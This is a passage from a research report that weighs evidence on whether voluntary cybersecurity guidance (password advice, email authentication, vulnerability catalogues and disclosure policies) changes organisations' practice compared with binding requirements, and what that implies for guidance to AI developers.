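A second trial, reported in *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), gave weaker results. It randomly divided 1,262 organisations, mostly from Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan, into two equal groups. One group received three emailed reports over five months and appeared in a public ranking. Its spam fell by roughly 18% on one measure, which was significant only at the 10% level, and hardly changed on another. No group received the reports without being publicly ranked, so the trial can't separate the effect of publicity from that of the emails. Fewer than half of the organisations opened an email.

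Choi and colleagues also report much larger reductions among organisations that were sending spam before the trial. This estimate is doubtful because organisations that start with spam will tend to send less later, while those that start with none cannot improve, and the statistical model does not account for these different trends.

The reports had no detectable effect on how many fraudulent "phishing" websites an organisation hosted. Few organisations hosted any, which made an effect hard to find. Choi and colleagues also suggest that companies have less incentive to remove phishing sites than to stop spam. Spam from a company's own machines is a sign that intruders may be inside its network, whereas a phishing site harms strangers and may belong to a paying customer.

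### From website owners to AI developers

General advice changed little in these experiments when it was merely available. The effect of a specific request ranged from nothing among network operators to about 23 percentage points among German website owners. Naming a legal duty and a fine added almost 20 points more, but that figure comes from one experiment in one country. The repair was also quick. Of the owners who fixed their site after using the researchers' free checking tool, a quarter had finished within 3.3 minutes of their first check and half within about two hours.

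Frontier AI developers are easier to reach than these owners because an agency can phone the right person, which removes the obstacle that ruined the largest email campaign. But protecting model weights from a capable intruder takes far more work than changing a setting. The network operators are a better comparison because they employ specialists and the measure takes them real work. They did not respond at all, but a developer has more to gain from protecting its own weights than an operator has from filtering traffic, so a request about weights should do better than a request for a measure that protects only outsiders.

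An agency that wanted the extra effect of legal wording would need a law to cite, such as the GDPR where a system handles Europeans' personal data.

A trial among frontier developers would provide little evidence because there are so few of them. If an agency sent a request to three of six developers, chosen at random, the clearest possible result would be that exactly those three adopted the measure. Even if the request had no effect and the same three would have adopted the measure anyway, there would be a one in 20 chance that the agency picked them. The developers would also talk to one another. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024), a trial among online advertising companies, did not warn its control group until the end, partly because companies with business ties could have passed the warning on.

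Enough smaller firms build on or adapt other companies' models to make a randomized experiment possible. An agency could, for example, find companies that release models without the cryptographic hashes called for in the UK code, write to a random half of them, and compare how many in each half publish hashes a few months later.

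## Measured practice where guidance was only advice: website passwords

Website passwords offer the largest measurement of what happens when a government agency publishes advice without enforcing it. NIST has advised on passwords for decades, and private websites are free to ignore its advice. An outsider can test whether a site's rules match the advice and, because NIST has reversed its position on some points, which edition they resemble.

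### How the advice changed

In 1985, NIST's predecessor recommended passwords of at least four characters, including a digit, for systems that needed little security. For systems that needed the most, it recommended six characters with upper- and lowercase letters, digits and symbols. The 2004 edition of the guidance also favoured complex passwords and told users to change them regularly. Federal agencies, companies and universities largely enforced both rules, as Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues report in *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2025).

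Both rules worked badly because people respond to them in predictable ways. If a site requires a capital, a digit and a symbol, someone who would have chosen "password" picks "Password1!". People who have to choose a new password every few months often change only a number in the old one. Apthorpe and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which researchers could work out 41% of new passwords from the old ones in an offline attack, where the site can't limit guesses.

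In 2017 NIST therefore advised sites to drop both rules and instead require at least eight characters, accept long passwords of any composition, and reject passwords that were common or had appeared in a leak. The current edition, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), changes "should not" to "shall not" for both rules and raises the minimum to 15 characters where a password is the only protection. As in the UK's AI code, "shall" marks a requirement that a private website must meet only if it wants to claim that it conforms.

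### Testing a site's rules from outside

Few websites publish their password rules in full, so Alroomi and Li wrote a program that infers them by trying to open accounts (*Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, 2023). The program first looks for any password the site accepts, such as Mx7-cS4@. It then capitalizes the lowercase letters and tries MX7-CS4@. If the site refuses, it must require a lowercase letter, because nothing else has changed. The program finds the length limits by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and later tries a common password from a known leak. Finally, it tries a password that should fail under the rules it has inferred. If the site accepts that password, something has gone wrong.

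This takes between 19 and 105 attempts per site, at least half an hour apart. In December 2021 Alroomi and Li ran the program on a list of the million most popular sites. It found sign-up pages on about 141,000 and produced complete results for 20,119. Most of these have simple sign-up forms, but the researchers checked 100 of the other sites by hand and found similar rules.

They then compared each site's rules with several published guidelines. US-CERT, in the table below, was a federal cybersecurity team that is now part of CISA.

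| Guideline | What a site's rules had to do | All sites | Sites in the top 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST 1985, lowest level | Require 4 characters and a digit | 16.7% | 27.4% |
| NIST 2004, level 1 | Require 6 characters, allow symbols | 42.1% | 77.9% |
| NIST 2004, level 2 | Require 8 characters and a mix of types, reject common passwords | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| US-CERT 2009 | Require 8 characters of all four types, allow 64, reject dictionary words and personal information | 0.3% | 0.5% |
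| NIST 2017, "should" items | Allow 64 characters, spaces, symbols and emoji, require no mix of types | 30.8% | 34.6% |
| NIST 2017, "shall" items | Require 8 characters, reject leaked passwords, dictionary words, repeats and sequences | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| NCSC 2018 | Require 8 characters but no mix of types, reject common passwords | 0.7% | 2.4% |

The groups in the table overlap, so a website can fit more than one edition of the advice. For example, a site that requires eight characters and has no other rule fits both level 1 of the 2004 advice and the "should" items of 2017.

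A site can also fit the advice by accident. The 2017 "should" items concern only what a site allows, so a site that accepts any password satisfies all of them. This was the most common policy in the study, at 8.3% of sites. Another 11.9% required a minimum of four to seven characters and had no other restriction. Together these groups make up about 20% of all sites, or roughly two-thirds of those that fit the "should" items. None of them meets the eight-character minimum in the same document, so most of their owners probably never thought about the advice.

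Alroomi and Li see the fit with older guidelines as evidence that guidance informs many sites' rules, though they acknowledge they can't tell whether an owner chose to follow it. The low figures support a firmer conclusion, because a guideline can't have persuaded more sites than meet it. Only 1.8% of these sites met all of NIST's "shall" items, and only about 12% rejected a common leaked password, so NIST's advice can't have persuaded more than those shares to do either.

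Software suppliers seem to have had more influence. The most common minimum length was five characters, which none of the guidelines recommends. Of 500 sites with this minimum, 85% used the shop-building service Shopify, whose support staff confirmed that five was its default. An arbitrary number shared by so many Shopify sites is good evidence that they took it from the supplier. If Shopify raised its default to eight, perhaps a third of the sites in the study would meet the recommended minimum without their owners having to read the guidance.

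### Old rules outlast the advice behind them

Leading websites have less excuse for weak password policies than small shops, which may have no one who reads NIST's publications. Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan, in *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, tested 120 top websites and found that only 13% followed all the relevant best practices from research. Three-quarters did not stop users from choosing the most common passwords. According to Princeton University's page of the same title (2022), 71 of the 120 accepted all 40 common passwords the researchers tried.

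Lee and colleagues also found that 45% of the leading sites still required particular types of character, compared with about 15% of sites in Alroomi and Li's much larger sample. The methods differ, but the gap makes sense because large sites may have to remove an old rule built into their systems, while sites that never had the rule already comply with the new advice.

Old password rules persist at universities too. Apthorpe and colleagues read the policies that 135 universities and colleges in the US and Canada had posted online, and updated their results in May 2025. Of these institutions, 70% required everyone to use multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Yet 46% still required everyone to use a mix of character types, and 27% required regular password changes. Posted policies may differ from what the universities' systems enforce. The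 researchers asked 100 IT departments to confirm their findings and got only four useful replies.

The effort of changing the old rules doesn't fully explain why they survive. A university that stops requiring regular password changes has to alter some settings once, and its support staff then deal with fewer forgotten passwords. Apthorpe and colleagues suggest that the new advice has been slow to reach the people who set the rules. But one institution explained on its website why it was introducing regular changes even though experts no longer recommended them, so some of the people in charge know the advice and disagree with it.

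The best evidence on timing comes from Germany, where the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) stopped recommending regular password changes in early 2020. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) compared a 2019 survey of German companies with three later ones. The share that made staff change passwords every 90 days fell from 33.3% in 2019 to 6.2% in 2023, while the share that explicitly said they had no such rule rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. But when asked directly in 2023, 45% of companies said they still required regular changes.

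This is some of the strongest evidence here that official advice changes practice. Researchers had criticised the rule for about a decade and NIST had already dropped it, but only one of the 54 respondents in 2019 said their company had done so. The 2019 survey, *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number*, also found that many companies' rules had matched the BSI's earlier advice. However, the research had no comparison group, and the respondents differed from year to year. The researchers also recruited them through the BSI's own newsletter, so these companies were more likely than most to hear of the change.

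Gerlitz and colleagues asked why companies kept the rule. Of the 36 respondents who answered in 2023, 17 said it improved security. Others said they had to keep it because of their chief executive, a customer or an official requirement, and one company that was dropping the rule still had to convince its auditor. Princeton CITP's *Most top websites are not following best practices in their password policies*, a blog post about the 120-site study, also suggests that auditors may be recommending outdated practices. When auditors and customers copy advice into their own requirements, it gains some force, but the agency can no longer withdraw it just by publishing a new edition. AI guidance could have the same problem, and AI systems change faster than passwords do.

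Leading websites show little sign of having caught up since. *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update Processes* (Krause, Suray and colleagues, 2025) examined 111 of them between September 2024 and February 2025. Only one effectively checked for leaked passwords. Some still made passwords expire, and some accepted six-character passwords. The study covered the forms for changing and resetting passwords, not those for opening an account, so its results can't be combined with the earlier studies to calculate a trend.

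### Why stricter advice has fewer followers

Alroomi and Li found that far fewer sites meet the stricter version of each guideline. The share falls from 42.1% to 5.5% between the two levels of the 2004 advice, and from 30.8% to 1.8% between the "should" and "shall" items of the 2017 advice.

Full compliance is low partly because a site has to meet every item on the list to count. About 25% of sites required eight characters, 28% rejected dictionary words and 12% rejected a leaked password. If sites made these choices independently, only 0.25 × 0.28 × 0.12 = 0.8% would do all three. Measuring full compliance can therefore make uptake look lower than it is for any single measure. *Evaluating Password Composition Policy and Password Meters of Popular Websites* (2023) tested 100 popular sites against NIST's criteria and found that, on average, 53.5% did not comply. The remaining 46.5% looks much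 better than the 13% of sites that followed everything in the study by Lee and colleagues.

The rest seems to depend on how much work a measure takes. As Alroomi and Li interpreted them, the BSI's 2019 and 2020 guidelines differed only in that the later version added a check against common passwords. The added check reduced the share of sites that complied from 14.6% to 5.9%, and from 32.7% to 7.2% among the top 10,000 sites. Blocking common passwords requires a list and code to check it, whereas changing a minimum length means changing one number. Alroomi and Li suspect that many sites don't block common passwords because popular web software doesn't fully support it. Georgia Tech's *Investigating the Password Policy Practices of Website Administrators* (2023) similarly found that software defaults and compatibility with existing systems influenced administrators' choices.

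Multi-factor login is an exception that supports this explanation. Most of the universities required it, although it is more demanding than any password rule. Most of them used a ready-made product from a company such as Duo or Microsoft, and universities have their own reasons to want protection from intruders. The spread of multi-factor login is therefore weak evidence that NIST's advice influenced them, but it shows that organisations will adopt a demanding measure if they can buy it and benefit from it.

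### Goals and steps

Advice can also fail because it doesn't tell anyone what to do. In *Security Best Practices*, Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot (2022) distinguish a practice, a specific means of achieving an outcome, from the outcome itself. They applied this distinction to 1,013 pieces of advice on securing internet-connected devices, which the British government had collected from industry, public bodies and academics. Only 32% described something a reader could act on.

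Barrera and colleagues also examined the 13 guidelines in the UK's code of practice for such devices. The government called them "practical steps", but the researchers judged that they were not actionable. "Minimise exposed attack surfaces", for example, leaves engineers to work out which functions to remove and how. The researchers' definition of "actionable" is demanding, since it excludes even the guideline to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which an outsider can at least look for. There is also a case for stating goals rather than methods, because a goal can remain valid when technology changes and lets engineers choose the best method for their product.

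Barrera and colleagues analysed the wording of advice but did not measure whether anyone followed it. The password studies suggest that clear wording is not enough. A minimum of eight characters is about as concrete as advice can be, but three-quarters of the sites in the large study didn't require it. Under a draft web standard from 2021, one fixed address on each site should lead to its password-change form, so that password managers can find it. Krause and colleagues found that only six of the 111 sites had done this, and only one of those led straight to the form. The change is simple, but it mostly benefits users and the makers of password managers.

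Vague wording makes compliance harder to judge. The BSI asked for "sufficient" length and complexity, which Alroomi and Li took to mean at least eight characters of at least two types. A different reading would have changed the 14.6% figure.

The same test separates items in the AI guidance. Under the 2023 Guidelines, a developer is expected to understand the value of AI-related assets, which is neither a step nor a checkable result. Protecting the model, a topic under secure deployment, is a goal. Controls that would stop a curious employee might not stop a foreign intelligence service, so two developers with very different security could both claim to have met it. The UK code calls for developers to release cryptographic hashes with a model, which is a step they can carry out with free software.

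Of the three, the hashes are the most likely to spread, especially if the software for publishing models produces them by default. But a hash doesn't stop an intruder from copying model weights, and the measures that could are much harder to turn into a simple step or a default setting.

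## The same security measure advised to some and required of others

The password studies show how many websites meet official advice, but not how many more would meet it if a government required them to. Three cases allow a rough estimate of the effect of a requirement. Britain first recommended a security measure to makers of connected devices and later required it. The US government ordered its civilian agencies to block forged email, and later to repair certain software flaws by a deadline, but companies could ignore both orders. Governments did not assign these requirements at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of each result. Much of the data also comes from companies that sell remedies for the security problems they measure.

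### Connected devices: a code, then a law

Britain's 2018 code of practice for internet-connected devices asked manufacturers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. Regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act made this compulsory for consumer devices from 29 April 2024. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) reports that Britain was the first country to require it.

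Since 2018, Copper Horse, a security consultancy, has checked whether manufacturers' websites offer a way to report a security flaw. It finds the manufacturers through the bestseller lists of retailers around the world. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports the yearly results.

| Year | Manufacturers with a disclosure policy | Change in points | Status in Britain |
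|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.70% | | Voluntary |
| 2019 | 13.30% | +3.60 | Voluntary |
| 2020 | 18.90% | +5.60 | Voluntary |
| 2021 | 21.60% | +2.70 | Voluntary |
| 2022 | 27.11% | +5.51 | Voluntary |
| 2023 | 23.99% | −3.12 | Voluntary |
| 2024 | 35.59% | +11.60 | Compulsory from April |
| 2025 | 40.53% | +4.94 | Compulsory |

From 2018 to 2022 the share rose by about 4.4 points a year. Whether it rose faster under the law depends on the starting year. From 2023 to 2025 it rose by (40.53 − 23.99) ÷ 2 = 8.3 points a year, nearly twice as fast. From 2022 to 2025 it rose by (40.53 − 27.11) ÷ 3 = 4.5 points a year, about the same as before.

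The two answers differ because Copper Horse enlarged its sample in 2023, from 332 manufacturers to 446. It found 90 policies in the smaller sample and 107 in the larger one. If nothing else had changed, 17 of the 114 extra manufacturers, or 15%, would have had a policy. A calculation that starts in 2022 therefore compares different groups of companies. One that starts in 2023 compares similar groups but includes only one measurement from before the law, so it can't show how fast the larger group was already improving.

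Copper Horse's own forecasts don't establish whether the law added anything, because they covered only the original manufacturers. Before the law came into force, Copper Horse extended the trend in its original sample and expected about 35% in 2024 and just under 40% in 2025. The results almost exactly matched these forecasts, but they also included the newcomers, which had started well behind.

Changes to the list can't explain the whole jump in 2024. The number of manufacturers with a policy rose by 56 that year, but Copper Horse added only 34 companies. Even if all 34 had a policy, and leaving out Dyson, whose policy the researchers had missed in 2023, at least 21 manufacturers already on the list must have published one.

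The content of the new policies is better evidence that the law had an effect. To pass Copper Horse's stricter test, which is modelled on the British requirements, a manufacturer must also say how long it will take to deal with a report.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with timelines | 42 (9.4%) | 97 (21.2%) | 136 (27.7%) |
| Policy without timelines | 65 (14.6%) | 66 (14.4%) | 63 (12.8%) |
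| No policy | 339 (76.0%) | 295 (64.4%) | 292 (59.5%) |

All of the net growth was in policies with timelines. If manufacturers had just been catching up with good practice, some of the growth should have been in simpler policies without timelines. Panesar and colleagues noticed that many new adopters mention the British law by name or keep the policy among their legal notices, where a security researcher might not look. Some of these companies may also have been preparing for other laws, since Australia has adopted matching rules and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require disclosure policies.

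Some of the growth before 2024, when the guidance was still voluntary, may be due to the coming law rather than the advice. Copper Horse based its stricter test on the planned British requirements as early as 2020, so attentive manufacturers had years of warning.

### What British shops sell

Most of the manufacturers in the global sample are based outside Britain, and some may not sell there, so a company without a policy isn't necessarily breaking British law. Copper Horse's checks on retailers come closer to measuring compliance. Its researchers list the makers of popular connected products at large retailers and count how many of those makers have a disclosure policy. Under British law, retailers share responsibility for compliance. The US government, by contrast, introduced only a voluntary labelling programme in 2024.

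| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 56.1% | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| European Union | 56.7% | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| United States | 37.9% | 45.3% | 77.8% |

Britain and the EU started with similar shares. In the first year, the British share rose by about 17 percentage points, compared with 5 in the EU and 7 in the US. Comparing these increases gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 10 to 12 points for the law's effect. A year later, the same method gives contradictory estimates, because Britain had gained about 10 points more than the EU since 2023 but about 10 points fewer than the US.

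One reason may be that manufacturers sell the same products in many countries. A company that publishes a policy to satisfy British law has also published it for American customers, so the law improves the comparison group and the estimate shrinks. The samples are also small, and the researchers changed their method. In 2025 they looked at no more than 15 manufacturers per retailer, but the year before they had looked at 29 for Walmart. Walmart's share rose from 28% to 73% between those two years. The first-year estimate is probably better, but it could easily be wrong by several points.

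Compliance in Britain was still incomplete more than a year after the law took effect. Currys, John Lewis and Argos had reached 100% in the 2025 check, but six of the 15 popular manufacturers on Amazon's British site had no policy.

Some manufacturers with a policy are slow to answer reports. HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for manufacturers, publishes how often each client responds within its recommended times. Panesar and colleagues found a rate of 33% for the barbecue maker Weber, which they say seems to have adopted a policy because of legislation. The rate for the exercise company Peloton was 11%. Some flaws, especially in hardware, take a long time to investigate, so these rates don't prove neglect. The link to Tefal's policy printed in its product manuals no longer worked.

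Manufacturers that sell connected devices to businesses have done much better, although the British law covers only consumer products. Of the 48 that Copper Horse tracks, 44 (92%) have a disclosure policy. Many of these suppliers are probably large companies with security teams. Business customers are also more likely to ask about security, and a law adds little when buyers already demand a measure.

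### Forged email

Email was designed without a check on the sender's address, so a criminal can send a message that appears to come from a tax office. Two techniques help a receiving server detect this. The owner of a domain such as agency.gov can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the sending server can add a digital signature. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), which came later, connects these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner tell other servers what to do with a message that fails.

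The owner can choose one of three policies. Under "none", the receiving server delivers the message as usual and the owner gets reports about failures. Under "quarantine", the message goes to the spam folder, and under "reject" the server refuses it. Publishing a "none" policy takes a few minutes but doesn't stop any forged mail. Moving to "reject" takes more work, because the owner first has to find every legitimate sender, including outside firms that send newsletters or payslips. Otherwise, servers will refuse their messages too.

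DMARC is useful for comparing orders with advice because each domain owner publishes its policy in the domain name system, where anyone can read it. Much of the benefit also goes to other people, so companies left to themselves would probably adopt it slowly.

On 16 October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, issued a binding directive on email and web security. It gave civilian agencies one year to adopt DMARC's "reject" setting, according to SecurityWeek. Federal News Network reported that about 20% of agencies used DMARC in some form at the time. The security company Agari counted 34% in November and 47% in December, and later reported 81%, according to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*.

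Valimail, another vendor, later counted agencies that blocked or quarantined forged mail separately from those that had only published a policy. According to MeriTalk's report on the count, 79% of agencies had a DMARC record and 93% of those enforced it, so about 73% of all agencies did. The private-sector rate was closer to 30%.

The 43-point gap ignores where each group started. The starting figures are incomplete, but they are enough to calculate a minimum for the difference in differences. If 20% of agencies used DMARC in any form, no more than 20% can have been enforcing it, so their enforcement rate rose by at least 53 points. The private-sector rate can't have risen by more than 30 points, even if it started at zero:

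(73 − 20) − (30 − 0) = 23 points.

The true figure is probably higher. If 15% of companies were already enforcing DMARC in 2017, for example, the estimate would be 38 points. The 30% may also refer only to companies that have a DMARC record, in which case the share of all companies was lower. But the vendors didn't all count the same way. If Agari's 34% is a better starting point than 20%, the minimum falls to 9 points. However, Agari took that measurement a month after the order, when some agencies may already have responded.

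Many companies also have more outside firms sending mail in their name than agencies do, which makes "reject" riskier for them. Military domains would be a closer comparison, since they belong to the same government but fall outside DHS directives. Still, a rise from at most 20% to 73% is hard to explain without the order, especially since agencies made much of that progress within a year of it.

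Many agencies missed the order's one-year deadline, according to Agari, Valimail and a third vendor, Proofpoint. Valimail found that about a quarter of agencies were still not enforcing DMARC. According to CISA's *BOD 18-01*, DHS also granted a temporary exception to another part of the directive a month before the deadline, because agencies could not easily disable an old encryption method in their mail systems.

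### Flaws that attackers already use

Publishing a DMARC policy is largely a one-off job, but repairing software flaws is ongoing work. In November 2021, CISA issued a directive on flaws that attackers were already exploiting, along with a public catalogue of them. A flaw goes on the list if it has a standard identifying number, CISA has credible evidence of attacks, and a repair or other remedy exists. Under the 2021 directive, each entry gave agencies a deadline, usually between one week and six months away. CISA urges everyone else to give the same flaws priority.

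*KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. It fell by 31% among state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service.

These are relative declines, and the officials give no starting levels. If both groups had begun with 50% of flaws open that long, agencies would have ended at 14% and the others at about 35%. But if the others had begun at 20%, they would also have ended at about 14%, and their decline would have been smaller only because they had less to improve. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of advice, since the organisations outside the federal government had volunteered for scans that identified their flaws, and agencies had a dashboard that displays their open flaws.

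Independent evidence comes from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning the internet. Its study *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) covered about 1.4 million organisations during 2023. Bitsight could detect 195 of the listed flaws, about a fifth of the catalogue, and only on internet-facing systems. Organisations had fixed 40% of these flaws by CISA's deadline. The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* applies that figure to organisations outside the federal government, but in the study it covers all organisations, including federal agencies.

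Edwards reports that federal agencies fixed, on average, 63% more flaws on time than other organisations. In absolute terms the average gap was about 15 percentage points, which gives a better sense of how many more flaws were fixed. The study also includes a figure of 56%, but that comes from a worked example for critical flaws with a one-week deadline. Agencies fixed 53.6% of those on time and other organisations 34.2%, a relative gap of just under 57%.

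Even those 15 points may not all be due to the order. Federal agencies are mostly large, while the comparison group includes many small organisations, and Edwards found that larger organisations repair listed flaws faster, probably because they keep better track of their systems. However, some companies may have treated CISA's deadlines as a standard to meet, which would make the order look less effective than it was.

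### Whether companies follow the list or the danger

The catalogue may also have influenced companies that were free to ignore it. Edwards found that organisations took a median of about 175 days to repair a listed flaw and 621 days to repair any other. The catalogue may not have caused this difference, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are using, and a company has good reason to fix those first even if it has never heard of CISA.

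Severity explains part of the difference. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the study were rated critical, compared with 30% of the others. Organisations repaired listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, and listed high-severity flaws, one step below critical, 1.8 times as fast. They repaired listed and unlisted medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed. If the list itself were a strong influence, it should have sped up repairs of medium-severity flaws too.

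Organisations fixed listed flaws that criminals had used in ransomware attacks about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws. CISA didn't add public ransomware labels to the catalogue until October 2023, near the end of the study period, so most organisations can't have been responding to the label. They may have heard of the attacks from the news, their suppliers or a private warning from CISA, which began a pilot scheme for such warnings in March 2023.

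Some companies also act before CISA does. In 2025, customers of Qualys, whose software finds and tracks flaws, had repaired 12.1% of cases before CISA listed the flaw, counting each affected machine as a separate case. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) puts the 2024 figure at 16.6%. The listing can't have caused those repairs, and later repairs could be due to the listing, the danger posed by the flaw, or both.

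CISA estimates a much smaller difference than Bitsight does. Goldstein and colleagues report that the average repair was nine days faster for listed flaws than for others, and 36 days faster for those facing the internet. Both results can be correct, because an average repair time normally leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet, whereas Edwards's method takes them into account. The results do not show that listing a flaw makes companies repair it 446 days sooner.

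A fairer test would compare listed flaws with equally severe flaws that attackers also use but CISA has left out. Edwards believes such flaws exist. Researchers could also examine whether repairs speed up in the days after CISA lists a flaw that attackers have been using for months. The catalogue probably has some influence, partly because Qualys, Tenable and other vendors have built it into the tools companies use to decide what to repair first. As with password rules, a company may follow official advice because its software applies it by default.

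### Slower repairs and new deadlines

Repair rates worsened in 2025, although CISA's advice to fix listed flaws first had not changed. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that more than 13,000 organisations fully repaired 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

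Abbasi blames the workload. The number of cases in Qualys's data grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Companies repaired more of them than ever, and the median time from finding a case to closing it stayed at nine days. But 35% were still open four weeks after CISA had listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. The nine days can't be compared directly with Verizon's 43 days, which measure how long an organisation took to repair a flaw completely. Bitsight's 175 days come from a different population, because Bitsight scans organisations whether or not they pay anyone to look for flaws.

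Qualys sells automated repair, so it has an interest in concluding that human teams can't keep up. But its figures illustrate a limit on advice. The catalogue was useful because it identified the few flaws companies should fix first, and that becomes harder as the list grows. The median organisation in Verizon's study had 16 listed flaws to repair in 2025, up from 11.

In June 2026 CISA replaced the old deadlines with Directive 26-04, partly because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. The deadline now depends on whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives total control of the software. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of these four conditions,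 which reduce to six rules.

| Flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|
| In the catalogue, at least two of the three conditions apply | 3 days |
| In the catalogue, one condition or none applies | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue, all three conditions apply | 3 days |
| Not in the catalogue, system exposed and one other condition applies | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue, system exposed or attack automatable, but no shorter deadline applies | 60 days |
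| Not in the catalogue, system not exposed and attack not automatable | Next major upgrade |

If a listed flaw in the first row gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether an intruder has already used it. The accompanying guidance recommends reporting on that check within 72 hours of the listing, according to Inside Privacy.

The directive lets agencies postpone most of the work so they can do the urgent part faster. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines. Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline. The law firm Wiley calls the deadlines "aggressive,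 bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow.

That mistake would turn the directive into a standard for companies without a change in the law. It would also make the new deadlines harder to study, because companies would no longer be a group that had received only advice.

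### How much an order adds, and where it stops

In all three cases, organisations under a legal duty generally did better than those only advised. The best estimates of the gap are at least 23 points for forged email, about 15 points for repair deadlines, and 10 to 12 points for disclosure policies in the first year of the British law. The email estimate is the most convincing because the change was large and rapid, and it measures a working protection that anyone can check. The disclosure estimate is the weakest, and it measures only written policy.

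The email order may have achieved more than the repair deadlines because the tasks differ. An agency that reaches "reject" can mostly leave the setting alone, but one that meets every repair deadline this month faces new ones the next. An order to repair flaws can also add less, since companies have their own reasons to fix flaws that could let an intruder in. Blocking forged mail does more for outsiders, and companies left more of that work undone.

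Agencies' compliance with an earlier directive varied even though it was mandatory. From May 2015, DHS required agencies to repair critical flaws on internet-facing systems within 30 days, and it checked the results with its own scans. According to GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, compliance reached 87% by 2017 and later declined, which DHS officials blamed on a 35-day government shutdown. Over four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws (69%) on time. There was no comparison group, but the requirement was new, and GAO judged that directives had often been effective.

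These rates are higher than the 53.6% that Edwards found for agencies with one-week deadlines, although the flaws and methods differed. A one-month deadline is easier to meet than a one-week deadline, so an agency could miss more deadlines under a stricter directive and still repair flaws faster. Compliance rates alone are therefore a poor way to compare directives.

Exposure to attack is closer to what governments want to reduce. According to The Record, CISA found that federal systems' exposure to attack through listed, internet-facing flaws fell by 79% between the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, even as the catalogue grew. However, CISA was judging its own programme, and the figure doesn't count break-ins.

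DHS also struggled to do its own part. GAO found that DHS had confirmed agencies' reports for some directives but not others. A directive on the government's most important systems required DHS to carry out 142 in-depth assessments a year, but it completed 61 in fiscal year 2018 and 73 in fiscal year 2019. The email directive didn't depend on such inspections, because outsiders could read every agency's policy.

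An order to protect model weights would depend heavily on inspectors with access to the developer's systems and the skill to test them. A government can't scan the internet to find out whether a developer's staff could copy the weights, or whether an intruder already has. Without inspectors, officials would mostly rely on the developer's own account of its security, as they do when the guidance is voluntary.

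## Surveys and government audits of uptake

Governments learn about the uptake of voluntary guidance mostly by asking organisations about themselves. A survey can cover thousands of firms cheaply, but respondents may exaggerate or misremember. The longest records come from two general programmes, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in the US and the Cyber Essentials certificate in Britain. Surveys on AI are newer and smaller, and mostly cover companies that use AI or sell security for it.

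### Counting users of the NIST framework

NIST published its framework in February 2014, a year after an executive order called for one to protect critical infrastructure. The original version sorts security work into five functions: identify what needs protection, protect it, detect attacks, respond to them and recover. Each function contains more specific outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of devices. An organisation compares the outcomes it achieves now with those it wants, then plans how to close the gap. A 2024 revision added a sixth function, governance.

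Each organisation sets its own target, so two companies can both truthfully say they use the framework when one has far better security than the other. This makes adoption hard to define, and for years almost nobody measured it. Nine federal agencies share responsibility for 16 critical sectors, such as banking, energy and water. GAO's 2018 audit, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, found that none of the nine had measured how far organisations in its sectors had adopted the framework. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that agencies had measured adoption in three sectors, taken first steps in four, and not started in the other nine, although the framework was eight years old.

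The three sectors were defence, government facilities and water. Organisations in the first two weren't free to ignore the framework. Defence contractors must meet security requirements in their contracts, which the Defense Department could match to the framework. The government facilities sector consists of federal agencies, and an executive order required them to report on their plans for implementing the framework. Only the water figures cover organisations that could choose whether to use it.

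Elsewhere they had little power to require answers. The Treasury told GAO it could not compel banks and other financial firms to share data on their use of the framework.

### The 32% improvement at water utilities

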